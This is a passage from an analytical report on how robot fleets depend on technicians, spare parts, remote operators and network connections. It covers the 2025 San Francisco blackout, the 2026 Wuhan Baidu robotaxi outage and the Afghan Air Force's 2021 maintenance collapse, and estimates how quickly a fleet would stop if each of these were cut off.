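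Skilled technicians seem to be scarcer. Waymo pays for scholarships for technicians and helped create an automotive technology program at Bronx Community College, Burleigh reports. The truck company Aurora supports an apprenticeship in Dallas that covers diagnostics, sensor calibration and repair, according to Interiano. Companies would have less reason to pay for such training if they could easily hire people with these skills.

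### Humanoids and warehouse robots

Makers of humanoids have published little about how often their robots break. Figure reported in November 2025 that its second-generation robots had worked at a BMW plant in South Carolina for 11 months and run for more than 1,250 hours. The forearm failed most often, because it packs many joints and wires into a small space. Figure didn't say how many repairs the robots needed, and 1,250 hours is only about 52 days of round-the-clock work. Figure's newer robots may last longer.

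Amazon, which had deployed a million warehouse robots by mid-2025, said its most automated warehouse, in Louisiana, needed 30 percent more maintenance and engineering staff. Adding robots may therefore make a warehouse more dependent on technicians, even as it needs fewer people to move goods.

Suppliers often advertise uptime of 99 percent or more, but that figure depends on technicians repairing the robots. If each repair takes one hour, a robot with 99 percent uptime breaks down about every four days. If each repair takes ten hours, a robot with the same uptime breaks down about every six weeks. Without technicians, the robot with the longer repair time would last ten times as long as the other. A broken robot can also block an aisle, stopping robots that still work until someone clears the way.

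### A simple model of decay

Suppose that each robot needs a human repair every M days on average, that it is equally likely to fail on any day, and that nobody comes to fix it. The share of the fleet still working after t days is then

share working = e^(−t/M)

Half the fleet has stopped after about 0.69 × M days.

| Average days between repairs (M) | Working after 7 days | Working after 30 days | Half has stopped after | Nine tenths has stopped after |
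|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 37% | 1% | 5 days | 16 days |
| 30 | 79% | 37% | 21 days | 69 days |
| 90 | 93% | 72% | 62 days | 207 days |

M depends on what counts as a necessary repair. Suppose a robotaxi needs a deep clean every 14 days, has a sensor or computer fault every 60 days, damages a tire every 120 days and has a disabling collision every 500 days. These numbers are guesses, but they show how the daily rates add up:

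1/M = 1/14 + 1/60 + 1/120 + 1/500 ≈ 0.098, so M ≈ 10 days

Half the fleet would be out of service within about a week. If the cars carried cargo instead of passengers, the company could skip the deep cleans, because smells wouldn't matter. M, the average time before a car goes out of service, would then rise to 37 days, and losing half the fleet would take almost four weeks. A company that didn't carry passengers could therefore do without much of the depot's work.

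Losing some technicians shrinks a fleet but doesn't stop it. If the remaining staff can repair r robots a day, and each robot runs for an average of M days between failures, the fleet settles at r × M working robots, where repairs keep pace with failures. If M is 30 days, keeping 4,000 robots running takes about 133 repairs a day. If three quarters of the technicians left, the rest could make about 33 repairs a day and keep about 1,000 robots running. To halt a fleet this way, a government would have to remove nearly all the technicians and prevent the company from hiring replacements.

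Real fleets decay less smoothly because robots of one model share the same parts, and parts of the same age tend to wear out together. A recently serviced fleet might lose few cars for two months and then lose half its cars in two weeks. A faulty batch of sensors or a heat wave could also disable many robots at once.

A company can make its fleet last longer by driving it less. Tires and suspension wear with distance, so cars that drive half as far each day may last nearly twice as long. If the remaining cars take over the work of the broken ones, they will wear out faster. The company can also postpone maintenance such as tire rotation, but a car with a failed laser scanner may not drive unless engineers change its software.

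Technicians can also keep some cars running with parts from others. If ten kinds of part fail equally often, a car stopped by one failed part still has nine good parts that other cars can use. This helps a company that has lost its suppliers but still has technicians.

### The Afghan Air Force in 2021

The Afghan Air Force lost most of its maintenance staff within a few months in 2021, and a US watchdog, the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), recorded what happened. The United States had supplied most of the aircraft and paid contractors to maintain them, but its February 2020 agreement with the Taliban required these contractors to leave within 14 months.

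SIGAR warned the US Department of Defense about this in January 2021, in a classified audit it later released as *Afghan Air Forces* (2022). Afghan mechanics did 95 percent of the maintenance on the Mi-17, a Soviet-designed helicopter they knew well. They did 40 percent on two types of light plane and 30 percent or less on the other four types, including the American Black Hawk helicopter. SIGAR recommended that US commanders finish a plan to keep up essential maintenance if the contractors left. That month, the US-led command that trained the air force judged that without contractors, no aircraft type would remain effective in combat for more than a few months. The exact time would depend on the parts in stock, the skills of the Afghan mechanics and the timing of the withdrawal.

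Between April and June 2021, the number of contractors fell from 409 to 101, not counting those who worked on Mi-17s, according to SIGAR (2021). The share of Black Hawks ready to fly fell from 77 percent in April and May to 39 percent in June. For the AC-208, a light attack plane, the share fell from 93 to 63 percent. Treating the Black Hawks' decline as simple decay over a month would give an M of about 44 days, but battle damage added to the losses and some contractors were still at work.

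The Afghans were also flying their aircraft harder, because American air support had largely ended. Every type flew at least 25 percent beyond its recommended maintenance interval, which further strained the supply of parts. In July an Afghan lawmaker said that about a third of the air force's 160 aircraft couldn't fly for lack of spare parts, Task & Purpose reported. SIGAR's *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023) quotes Sami Sadat, a former Afghan general, as saying that 60 percent of the Black Hawks were grounded "in a matter of months".

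The Mi-17s met their readiness target for April to June and the Black Hawks missed theirs, as would be expected if local skills made the difference. But the C-130 transport planes also met their target, although the Afghans had few qualified mechanics for them. Only three C-130s were usable, so their record is weak evidence for or against that explanation.

The Taliban took Kabul on August 15, before the Afghan air force had completely worn out. Maintenance was only one cause of the collapse, and SIGAR also blames the loss of American airstrikes, a steep fall in morale and President Ashraf Ghani's frequent replacement of commanders. An article from Air University, the US Air Force's education institution, calls the contractors' departure the "last straw" after years of warnings.

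A robotaxi fleet resembles the Afghan Air Force in relying on outside contractors and on complex machines that ordinary mechanics can't fully repair. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Set Up Afghans for Failure* summarizes SIGAR's finding that the US had built an air force too advanced for Afghanistan to sustain. But helicopters need far more maintenance than cars per hour of use, and robotaxis don't operate under fire. Waymo also designed its own driving hardware, has plenty of money and operates in cities full of mechanics. It could hire some of them and guide them by video, as the contractors tried to do for the Afghans after leaving. A robotaxi fleet would therefore probably decline more slowly than Afghanistan's Black Hawk helicopters did, unless the state also stopped the company from hiring.

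The Afghans weren't ready for the contractors to leave, even though they had over a year's notice that it might happen and the warnings were specific. A company might prepare better because it has fewer people to persuade, but it has little reason to train a second set of technicians if it doesn't expect a conflict with its government.

### Where the parts come from

Waymo's cars contain parts from several countries. Each Ojai van comes from China to a plant in Mesa, Arizona, where Waymo's partner Magna adds 13 cameras, six radars and four lidars (laser scanners) (Alvarez, 2026, *953 Waymo Ojai robotaxis counted at Arizona factory, 684 ready to deploy*). The older Jaguar I-PACEs came from Austria, and Jaguar no longer makes them. Waymo (2025) states that it designs and assembles its self-driving technology in the United States, but assembly there can still depend on foreign components.

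| Part | Where it comes from | Substitute | When a shortage would probably show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tires, brake pads, wipers | Many suppliers in many countries | Any garage or parts shop | Hardly ever |
| Doors, glass, suspension | The carmaker and its suppliers | Parts from scrapped or stopped cars | Within months, as collisions use up stock |
| Cameras, radars, lidars | Assembled in the US, some components probably from abroad | Parts from stopped cars | Within months |
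| Computer chips | Mostly factories in Taiwan and South Korea | Existing stock | After a year or more, because chips rarely fail |
| Battery packs | Mostly Asian companies, some with factories in Europe or the US | Packs from stopped cars | After years, except for collision damage |

The parts that are hard to replace tend to last longest. Tires wear out within months, but a government could hardly stop a company from buying them. A battery pack that lasts 200,000 miles would need replacing after about three years if the car drove as much as a robotaxi does.

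China could stop exporting Ojais and their parts, and the US could block the same shipments at its ports, but San Francisco could do neither. Humanoids may be more exposed to such restrictions, because their motors use strong rare-earth magnets, most of which are made in China. In April 2025 Musk said that Chinese export controls on these magnets were affecting production of Optimus, and that China wanted assurances that the magnets wouldn't be used for military purposes. Robots already at work weren't affected, because they had their magnets.

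Stockpiles delay the effect further. If a fleet uses u parts a day and the company has S in stock, the shortage begins after S/u days. In August 2026 a hobbyist counted 953 Ojais from the air at the Mesa plant, Alvarez reports, and 684 of them already had self-driving hardware. Suppose each of Waymo's 4,000 cars needs one unobtainable part a year. About 11 cars a day would then drop out, and the 684 finished vans could replace them for two months. After that, the fleet would shrink by half in about eight months. If technicians used the spare vans for parts instead, they could probably keep the fleet at full size for much longer.

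Waymo is stockpiling these vans to expand its service, so using them as spares would slow that expansion. An import ban would hurt those plans at once, because the vans on the lot aren't enough to reach the planned 20,000 vehicles. Waymo could turn to Hyundai's Ioniq 5, which Hyundai also builds in Georgia. The August count already included a dozen of these with Waymo's hardware. A government worried about a fleet's growth could therefore use a parts or import ban to slow it long before the ban stopped any cars already on the road.

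## What happens when a fleet loses its remote operators?

A fleet can run for months without new spare parts, but it can have problems within an hour if its remote operators can't keep up. During a blackout in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars sent more requests for help than the operators on duty could answer fast enough. Cars waited at dark junctions and blocked buses, fire crews and an ambulance. With no operators at all, the cars would stop one by one as they met situations they couldn't resolve. If the connection failed as well, most would probably pull over within minutes.

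### How a car gets help

Much of what is publicly known about this work comes from letters that seven companies sent to Edward Markey, a Democratic US senator from Massachusetts. In February 2026 he asked them where their remote operators work, what those operators can make a vehicle do and how often they step in. Waymo replied in the most detail. According to its letter, a request goes roughly like this:

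1. The driving system meets something ambiguous, such as an obstacle in its lane, and sends a request. It may do so even when it could confidently go on.
2. Software passes the request to a free agent who has the training for that type of question.
3. The message takes about 150 milliseconds to reach a center in the United States, or 250 to reach one in the Philippines.
4. The car stays in control of itself in the meantime. In the vast majority of cases it resolves the problem before anyone answers.
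5. Otherwise the agent replies, for example by confirming that the cabin is clean or by suggesting a path around the obstacle.
6. The driving system checks the advice against what its sensors detect at that moment, then follows it, delays it or rejects it. In one of Waymo's examples, a car put off taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it.
7. The agent goes back into the pool and takes the next request, usually from a different car.

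The whole exchange takes a few seconds on average. Half of Waymo's agents work in two cities in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. Keeping about 70 of them on duty around the clock takes about 300 full-time staff. The most experienced agents are on the US-based Event Response Team, which deals with collisions, talks to police and riders, and arranges towing.

Of the seven companies, only Tesla told Markey that it allows remote driving, where a human controls the vehicle directly. Its operators first try milder commands, such as moving the car a short distance, rebooting a system or changing the destination. If these fail, an operator can take over a car that has nearly stopped and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. Tesla uses this to move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. Waymo has a more limited tool that lets an agent prompt a stopped car to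 move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles per hour. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

Delays matter much more when the remote operator is driving. Suppose the video takes a quarter of a second to reach the operator and the command takes as long to return. A car moving at 10 miles per hour travels about 7 feet in that half second, and one moving at 65 travels about 48 feet. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a summary of Senator Edward J. Markey's investigation published by his office, cites research suggesting that delays as short as 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous.

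The table covers all seven companies. Zoox is Amazon's robotaxi company, and Nuro and May Mobility also develop automated driving systems.

| Company | Where operators work | Remote driving? | One-way delay | If nobody answers or the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | No | 150 ms (US), 250 ms (Philippines) | Finds a place to pull over if the link fails |
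| Tesla | Austin, Palo Alto | Up to 10 mph | Withheld | Withheld |
| Zoox | Several US centers | No | 333 ms at worst | Can pull over by itself |
| Aurora (trucks) | Coppell (Texas), Pittsburgh | No | Withheld | Makes a safe maneuver, such as pulling off the freeway |
| Motional | Las Vegas | No | 300 ms to the operator, 80 ms back | Makes a controlled stop; field staff may come |
| Nuro | United States | No | 200 ms | Comes to a safe state if the link fails |
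| May Mobility | Ann Arbor | No | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst | Withheld |

According to Markey's office, every company claimed that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. The office doubts this, citing a National Transportation Safety Board investigation of a Waymo that relied on wrong information from a remote agent and illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out. The case shows that a remote agent can cause a car to break the law without being able to steer it, though a single case can't show how often vehicles fail to reject bad advice.

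### How often cars need help

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their vehicles need help. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and said it would reveal little about the driving system, since most requests resolve themselves. May Mobility objected that companies' figures aren't comparable. Several companies also argued that safety doesn't depend on the operators. Interiano explained that Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe even if nobody responds.

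This is a reasonable argument about safety, as long as the vehicle stops somewhere safe. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, doubts that it always does. Engineers class robotaxis as "level 4", which means that they can reach a minimal risk condition without human help. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith writes that a car arguably doesn't deserve this classification if it simply pauses in a busy lane while it waits for advice, which a human driver wouldn't do. He would put such a car at level 3, where the system may still need a human to take over.

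The companies' argument also doesn't cover whether the service would keep running. A car that has stopped safely is still out of service, and how soon cars would stop depends on the number the companies withhold.

Waymo's staffing puts a rough upper limit on how often its cars can get help from remote agents. If each answer takes 30 seconds, 70 agents can give at most 140 answers a minute. Waymo's fleet was driving about 400 miles a minute in February 2026, so agents could answer at most about one request every three miles. The true rate is probably much lower, because a center where everyone is always busy would have constant queues. If each answer takes only 10 seconds, the limit is three times as high.

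Many of those requests are precautions, and the car could continue without an answer. Suppose a car gets truly stuck once every 50 miles and drives at an average of 15 miles per hour. If every operator stopped working, half the cars would be stuck after a little over two hours of driving. If a car gets stuck only once every 500 miles, this would take 23 hours, and most cars would have needed to charge before then. Field staff could also free some of the stuck cars.

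These estimates assume the cars are still connected. Waymo's cars look for a place to pull over if they can't keep a stable connection, and Motional's also stop when they lose theirs. Losing the connection could therefore halt a fleet almost at once, whereas losing only the operators would take cars out of service over hours or days. But Motional describes its rule as a precaution, and a company could relax it by changing the software.

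### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and this worked well for the first few hours. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But at some intersections, they also requested confirmation from remote assistance before going. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was new, and they had caused no trouble in smaller outages.

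According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave California's utilities regulator, the company began calling cars back at about 3 p.m. because some of its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. confirmation requests rose far above normal, and answers began to take longer. Some cars waited at junctions until someone replied. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended the service and tried to park its cars or return them to depots. Service resumed the next day except where the power was still out.

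Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymos spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted under the regulator's rules as needing outside help. Some cars stopped more than once, so fewer robotaxis stalled than the "over 1,500" SFCTA described. In over 96 percent of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to fetch the others. Waymo points out that some stops had ordinary causes, such as traffic.

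*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account. The first fire crew to reach the burning substation, at 2:20 p.m., had to move a Waymo to make room for other units. This was more than two hours before the spike in requests, so a shortage of remote agents may not have been why the car was in the way. Later, a stopped Waymo held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire unit on its way to a second fire. Seven reports described Waymos blocking public transit vehicles, in one case for 41 minutes.

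City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. They spent more than two and a half hours on the calls, most of it on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes. The mayor finally contacted the company himself. The hotline had already failed during an emergency that June, when dispatchers made five calls but the problem remained until the mayor sent a text message.

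SFMTA found 42 reported robotaxi incidents that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It cautions that city staff had more urgent things to do than record them, so the true number was probably higher. It also can't fully separate the harm done by the cars from the harm done by the blackout. The city's 911 operators received about 40 percent more calls than on an average day, but the large majority didn't involve robotaxis. The robotaxi reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended service. One of Waymo's managers explained at a city hearing, covered by The Voice of San Francisco, that the company had let riders finish their trips. Cars that were already stuck also still needed answers from remote operators before they could leave.

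Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. This seems mostly right, although the software made the cars wait for confirmation. Waymo changed both the software and the operation. It can now mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests, and an alert warns staff when requests about dark traffic signals suddenly rise. It also gave its hotline staff more training and began to sort problems by urgency. It wouldn't tell the city's supervisors when it would have more staff for emergencies.

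These changes should help in the next blackout but may help less with other disruptions, such as the crowds that caused the gridlock of July 4, 2026. Later that month, Kevin Mullin, a Democratic congressman from the Bay Area, introduced a federal bill on robotaxis that get in the way of emergency crews, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026).

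### How a backlog builds up

Requests can quickly overwhelm a small staff. As an illustration, suppose 800 cars, close to the number of Waymos that drove in the blackout area, each send a request after every 2 minutes of driving and then wait for an answer. Seventy agents, about as many as Waymo has on duty worldwide, could answer 140 requests a minute if each request took 30 seconds. If no car had to queue, each would send a request every 2.5 minutes, for a total of 320 a minute.

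The queue doesn't grow forever, because a waiting car sends no new requests. It settles when the cars send exactly as many as the agents can answer. If W is the average wait in minutes, then

800 ÷ (2 + 0.5 + W) = 140, so W ≈ 3.2 minutes

Even with the staff working at full speed, about 450 cars are waiting at any moment (140 × 3.2), 70 are getting an answer and only 280 are driving.

| Driving time between requests | Agents | Average wait | Cars waiting |
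|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 70 | Close to zero | Very few |
| 10 minutes | 35 | 0.9 minutes | 65 |
| 2 minutes | 70 | 3.2 minutes | 450 |
| 2 minutes | 35 | 8.9 minutes | 625 |

With 70 agents, there is hardly any queue when vehicles drive more than about 5 minutes between requests, but the queue grows quickly when they drive less than that. Losing half the agents therefore does little harm on days with few requests but a lot of harm when requests are frequent.

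One request per dark signal can't explain the backlog. Even if the cars had crossed all 7,000 dark signals in the two hours before 6 p.m., they would have sent only 58 requests a minute, which 70 agents answering in 30 seconds could have handled easily. But the agents also had to serve Waymo's other cities, and some may not have had the right training. Answers may have taken longer than usual, or cars may have sent several requests from one junction.

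Smith suggests that companies may also sort and assign requests badly when they have too many, which can make delays much longer than the staff shortage alone would explain. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Answering the second car in a line achieves nothing until the first one moves, so the order in which agents answer requests matters.

### Could a state stop a fleet this way?

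Police in the United States could close Waymo's centers in Arizona and Michigan, but not those in the Philippines. If one center fails, Waymo's system automatically passes its work to the others, and the company can bring in extra agents. On a quiet day, the Philippine staff might manage most routine requests from the entire fleet. The cars would keep driving, but the staff couldn't immediately replace the Event Response Team, so no trained person would be available to talk to the police or send a tow truck after a collision.

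A government can interrupt the connection more easily than it can reach the staff. Messages from the Philippines have to travel over an American mobile network to get to a car in San Francisco, and a government can order network companies to block them. *Can a fleet be stopped through its servers, networks or software?* covers this method, as well as failures of a company's own systems, such as the robotaxi outage in Wuhan.

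Having operators abroad also gives the host country some power over the fleet. The Philippine government could close both sites or order the contractors there to stop work, which would remove half the agents. At the San Francisco hearing, Supervisor Bilal Mahmood asked Waymo how it could justify relying on people in the Philippines during a local emergency. In a letter quoted in MLex's *US Senator Markey probes autonomous vehicle companies about remote operators* (2026), Markey warned that intruders who took over a center abroad might gain "driver-like control" of thousands of vehicles. Waymo's agents can't drive the cars, so the warning is too strong in its case, but intruders could still give bad advice or leave requests unanswered if they got past the login keys before Waymo disconnected the site.

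For the same reason, a government that seized a Waymo center wouldn't gain control of the fleet. It could at most influence cars that sent the center a request, and only until the company moved the work elsewhere.

The company could also replace lost operators fairly quickly. It needs about 300 people, who can work anywhere with a good connection. Motional's training course lasts about 60 days, and Waymo's agents have to pass a test for each type of request, but a company in a hurry could start with engineers and supervisors who already know the system. Closing the offices would probably disrupt a fleet for days or weeks, and it would do more harm during a storm or a blackout, when cars need the most help.

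### Proposals to keep operators at home

Markey's office found that Waymo was the only one of the seven companies with remote operators abroad. Those operators hold Philippine driver's licenses. The office argues that distance adds delay and that foreign laws may protect data less well. Waymo answers that network quality matters more than distance. The added delay of a tenth of a second probably makes little difference to a car that is waiting for advice, but the concern about foreign laws is harder to dismiss.

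At the end of March 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey's office announced that he would soon introduce a bill with standards for where remote operators work, how long messages take and what qualifications operators need. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that he also asked the federal road safety agency to investigate.

The BUILD America 250 Act, a large transportation bill, would require all remote assistants, remote drivers and dispatchers for driverless trucks to be in the United States or its territories. The bill was before Congress in May, according to Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026). Aurora's operators already all work in the country, and the truck company Bot Auto has promised to keep its own there, according to FreightWaves' *Bot Auto commits to U.S.-based remote assistance operators*.

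California's legislature considered a stricter bill, SB 1246. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) analyzes the March 2026 version, which required remote assistants and remote drivers to be in the United States and hold California licenses, with one of them for every three robotaxis. Waymo had over 2,100 cars in the San Francisco and Los Angeles areas in 2026, so it would have needed about 700 operators on duty for those areas alone, ten times as many as it had worldwide. The rule would have prevented the backlog in the illustrative example, because 800 cars would have had 267 agents, who could give 533 answers a minute. It would also have made robotaxis much more expensive to run. Companies called many of the bill's requirements arbitrary and unworkable.

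The legislature later sent Governor Gavin Newsom a different version. It would require "remote drivers" to be in the US and hold a US license, according to *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from Senator Dave Cortese's office. Waymo says it has no remote drivers, so the effect on its Philippine agents would depend on how the law defines the term. *How have governments stopped or restricted robot fleets so far?* covers California's new rules for 2026 on how companies must respond to emergency crews.

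In Washington, DC, a revised bill from November 2026 would let the city's regulator set a ratio of operators to vehicles, limit operators' hours and require operators to hold a driver's license (Rogers, 2026, *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*).

The politicians behind these proposals mostly talk about safety, privacy and national security. But a rule that keeps all operators in the country would also put them within reach of its police and courts. A required ratio of operators to cars would strengthen the authorities' hold over the company by making its staff larger and harder to replace. The authorities would lose much of that hold if the cars stopped needing help.

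### Is AI taking over the operators' work?

Cars seem to need less help than they used to. Waymo told Markey that better software had materially reduced requests per mile and that it expected this to continue. Motional said that about 90 percent of its remote sessions in 2022 dealt with unusual stationary obstacles, but only about 6 percent did by early 2026, because its vehicles had become better at changing lanes and steering around things. Those figures are shares of all sessions, so they don't show how far the total fell. Motional also uses staff-reviewed paths as training data, so the operators' answers help prevent later requests.

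In all seven letters, people answer the requests that remain. An AI model in a data center could probably do some of this work already, such as checking a camera image for litter or a forgotten bag. Complicated street scenes would be harder, since the car's own AI has just failed to resolve them, but a larger model with more time to process the scene might still do better than the one on board. People may continue to deal with police after a crash for longer, partly because California law requires a human whom emergency officials can reach.

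A sudden rush of requests can still overwhelm a fleet's remote operators even if its cars usually need less help. Waymo expects to adjust its staffing as the rate of requests falls, so it may have little spare capacity when hundreds of cars need help at once during a blackout or an earthquake. AI agents would help because a company can start thousands of them within minutes if it has enough computers. The fleet would then depend less on 300 people in a few offices and more on the data centers where the models run.

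## Can a fleet be stopped through its servers, networks or software?

Robotaxis drive using onboard computers, but many of today's cars pull over or stop within minutes of losing contact with their company. On March 31, 2026, at least 100 robotaxis operated by the Chinese technology company Baidu stopped in traffic in Wuhan, probably because they had lost contact with its servers. A government could cause a similar halt by ordering mobile network operators to cut a fleet off. Sending the robots a stop command is harder, because the maker usually holds the keys that make a command valid.

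### What runs on board and what runs elsewhere

A car has to react to a child in the road within a fraction of a second, but a message to a data center and back may take that long or never arrive. Makers therefore put perception (recognizing objects from sensor data) on the robot itself. The software that chooses a path and moves the wheels or limbs usually runs there too. Many robotaxis also store a detailed map and compare it with sensor data to find their position.

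Servers usually handle work that involves many robots at once or that can wait. They also handle much of the authorization, which means checking that a robot, user or command has permission.

| Function | Where it usually runs | When its loss stops the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Perception, driving and movement | On board | At once |
| Traffic control between warehouse robots | A server, often in the same building | Within seconds |
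| Language and planning models of some humanoids | A data center | At once or after the current task |
| Dispatch | The company's servers | After the current task |
| Authorization | Servers, sometimes with a copy on board | At the next check, which may be minutes or months away |
| Maps | On board, with updates from servers | Only in time, as streets change |
| Software updates | The company's servers | Only in time, if at all |

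Whether losing a connection to a server stops a fleet depends on both what the server does and where it is. In many warehouses, a central program reserves floor space for each robot to prevent collisions. If that program runs in the building, cutting the internet connection won't stop the robots, although they may run out of orders.

Humanoids vary more in how much they depend on remote servers. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics system, presented in March 2025, ran its main model in a data center, and a smaller program on the robot turned the model's output into movement. Each exchange between them took about a quarter of a second, and the model sent several movements at a time to keep the motion smooth. A robot that lost the connection would have run out of instructions almost at once. Three months later the company released a version that runs entirely on the robot. Better onboard computers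 will probably make the data center optional for many tasks, though a larger remote model may still plan better.

A robotaxi carries everything it needs to finish a trip. If it stops when it loses its connection, that is mostly because its engineers designed it to, since nobody could then help it or talk to its passengers. WIRED reported that about 60 robotaxis run by Cruise, which General Motors later closed, stopped in San Francisco over a 90-minute period one night in June 2022 after losing contact with a Cruise server.

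### The Wuhan outage

Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, had more than 1,000 cars in Wuhan, according to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026). Police began receiving reports of cars blocking roads at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). In a video cited in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026), a traffic officer said at least 100 cars were affected. A later article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), puts the number at 80 to 100. That is about a tenth of the local fleet. Other cars may have been parked, charging, or stopped out of the way of traffic.

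Police and Baidu didn't say how long the fault lasted, but some passengers spent nearly two hours in their cars. One of them, Lu Guanggu, told Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, that his car stopped abruptly on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. Customer service didn't answer, and the app still showed the trip as active. After about 30 minutes, a recorded voice in the car said the cause was a "network issue". The doors opened, but he stayed inside because traffic was passing close by. The car left the main carriageway only after its SOS system responded.

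Another passenger saw an on-screen message about a driving system fault and waited ten minutes for staff who didn't come. The passenger then pressed the SOS button and within seconds reached an agent, who also mentioned a network fault, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). A different passenger's SOS calls kept cutting off, and it took more than 20 calls to customer service to reach anyone, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

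Police called the cause a "system failure" in their initial assessment and said nobody was hurt, although videos showed that other vehicles had hit some of the stopped cars. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the failure was more likely in the link between the cars and Baidu's servers than in the driving software. The passengers' accounts mostly fit this. At least one SOS call got through, so the mobile network was working for that car, and Lu's car could evidently still drive. But TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China’s Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) cites analysts who also considered a flaw in the system's algorithms possible. In July, 凤凰网 blamed a lost connection to the cloud platform but gave no source.

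On April 2 an official at the city's transport bureau promised to publish the results of an investigation. Five months later, FintecDaily reported, Baidu still hadn't disclosed the cause or what it had changed. It is therefore unclear what failed, why it stopped some cars and perhaps not others, and why they stopped in traffic lanes instead of pulling over. Reports of the outage came only from Wuhan, though Baidu runs the service in many cities. If a server shared by all those cities had failed, cars would probably have stopped elsewhere too.

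The fault trapped people for hours, but the service stayed suspended for four months. Apollo Go halted it across Wuhan on April 1, and China froze new robotaxi permits, as S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses* reported. In early August, users could again order cars in three districts. But in November, local authorities said the company was testing on roads in one district to prepare for a gradual return to commercial service, according to 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国* (2026). The August rides may have been part of a limited trial.

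China is now requiring cars to cope better with a lost connection. Under a June draft of its first mandatory safety standard for automated driving, the driving system shouldn't rely on remote assistance to drive. If communication failed, the car would have to respond by itself, for example by stopping safely (王, 2026, *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑*). TechNode reports that the final standard, which takes effect in July 2027, also covers remote assistance.

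These requirements should keep stopped cars out of traffic lanes, but they don't oblige a fleet to keep working without its connection, and some local rules require it to stop. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide, Shanghai requires companies to send data continuously to a public platform and to suspend activities if the transmission fails. A fleet following this rule would have to stop even if its cars could still drive safely.

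### When a government cuts the network

Russia had more internet shutdowns than any other country in 2025, according to estimates cited by The Moscow Times (2026). The authorities have regularly blocked mobile internet since May 2025 to keep Ukrainian drones from reaching their targets, according to *How Far Will the Kremlin Take Its Internet Crackdown* (Kolomychenko, 2025). In June 2025 there were 655 shutdowns of internet, mobile data or landlines, according to *Going dark* (Novaya Gazeta Europe, 2025). Many came after Ukraine attacked air bases with drones guided over mobile internet. The 2025 outages totalled 37,166 hours, more than the 8,760 hours in a year, so the total must count outages in different places separately.

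The Insider reported that the May shutdowns disrupted taxis, delivery apps and car-sharing. Chatham House's *Moscow internet blackouts* (2026) reports that the blackouts reached central Moscow and St. Petersburg in March 2026, and that taxi apps and courier services have been disrupted across Russia.

These reports mostly cover services with human drivers and couriers. The effect on delivery robots, which the Russian technology company Yandex uses in Moscow, is less well documented. A shutdown would probably disrupt robots more, because a taxi driver without an app can still pick up passengers at the curb, ask for directions and take cash. A robotaxi can't get its next trip without dispatch, and many would pull over before finishing the current one.

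Cutting off mobile internet across a whole city to stop one company's robots would also disrupt other businesses. Mobile internet carries 50 to 70 percent of Russia's data traffic, according to OSW's *Russia accelerates internet shutdowns* (2026), and shutdowns left shops in some cities unable to take card payments. The Russian government seems willing to accept such disruption, at least outside the capital. In *What Are the Costs for Russia and the Kremlin* (2026), an interviewer asks the economist Vyacheslav Shiryaev why the loss of mobile internet became a major event only when it reached the capital, although the regions had long lacked a stable connection. Shiryaev answers that the capital's residents are the most active on social media.

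Cutoffs can also be selective. From March 13, parts of Moscow regained access to a "whitelist" of approved sites, which included Yandex's services but left out taxi services, according to The Insider. Even approved sites worked only some of the time, but a government can use a whitelist to restore some services while a robot fleet stays cut off.

Officials who want to stop a particular fleet could order mobile network companies to suspend its connections. Each robotaxi connects through a SIM card or its electronic equivalent, and the network company has a record of which customer pays for it. The company could therefore suspend the 4,000 or so connections of Waymo's fleet without affecting anyone else. In the United States, orders to the three national carriers would cover most of the country. If the cars still stop when they lose their connection, the running time T would be minutes.

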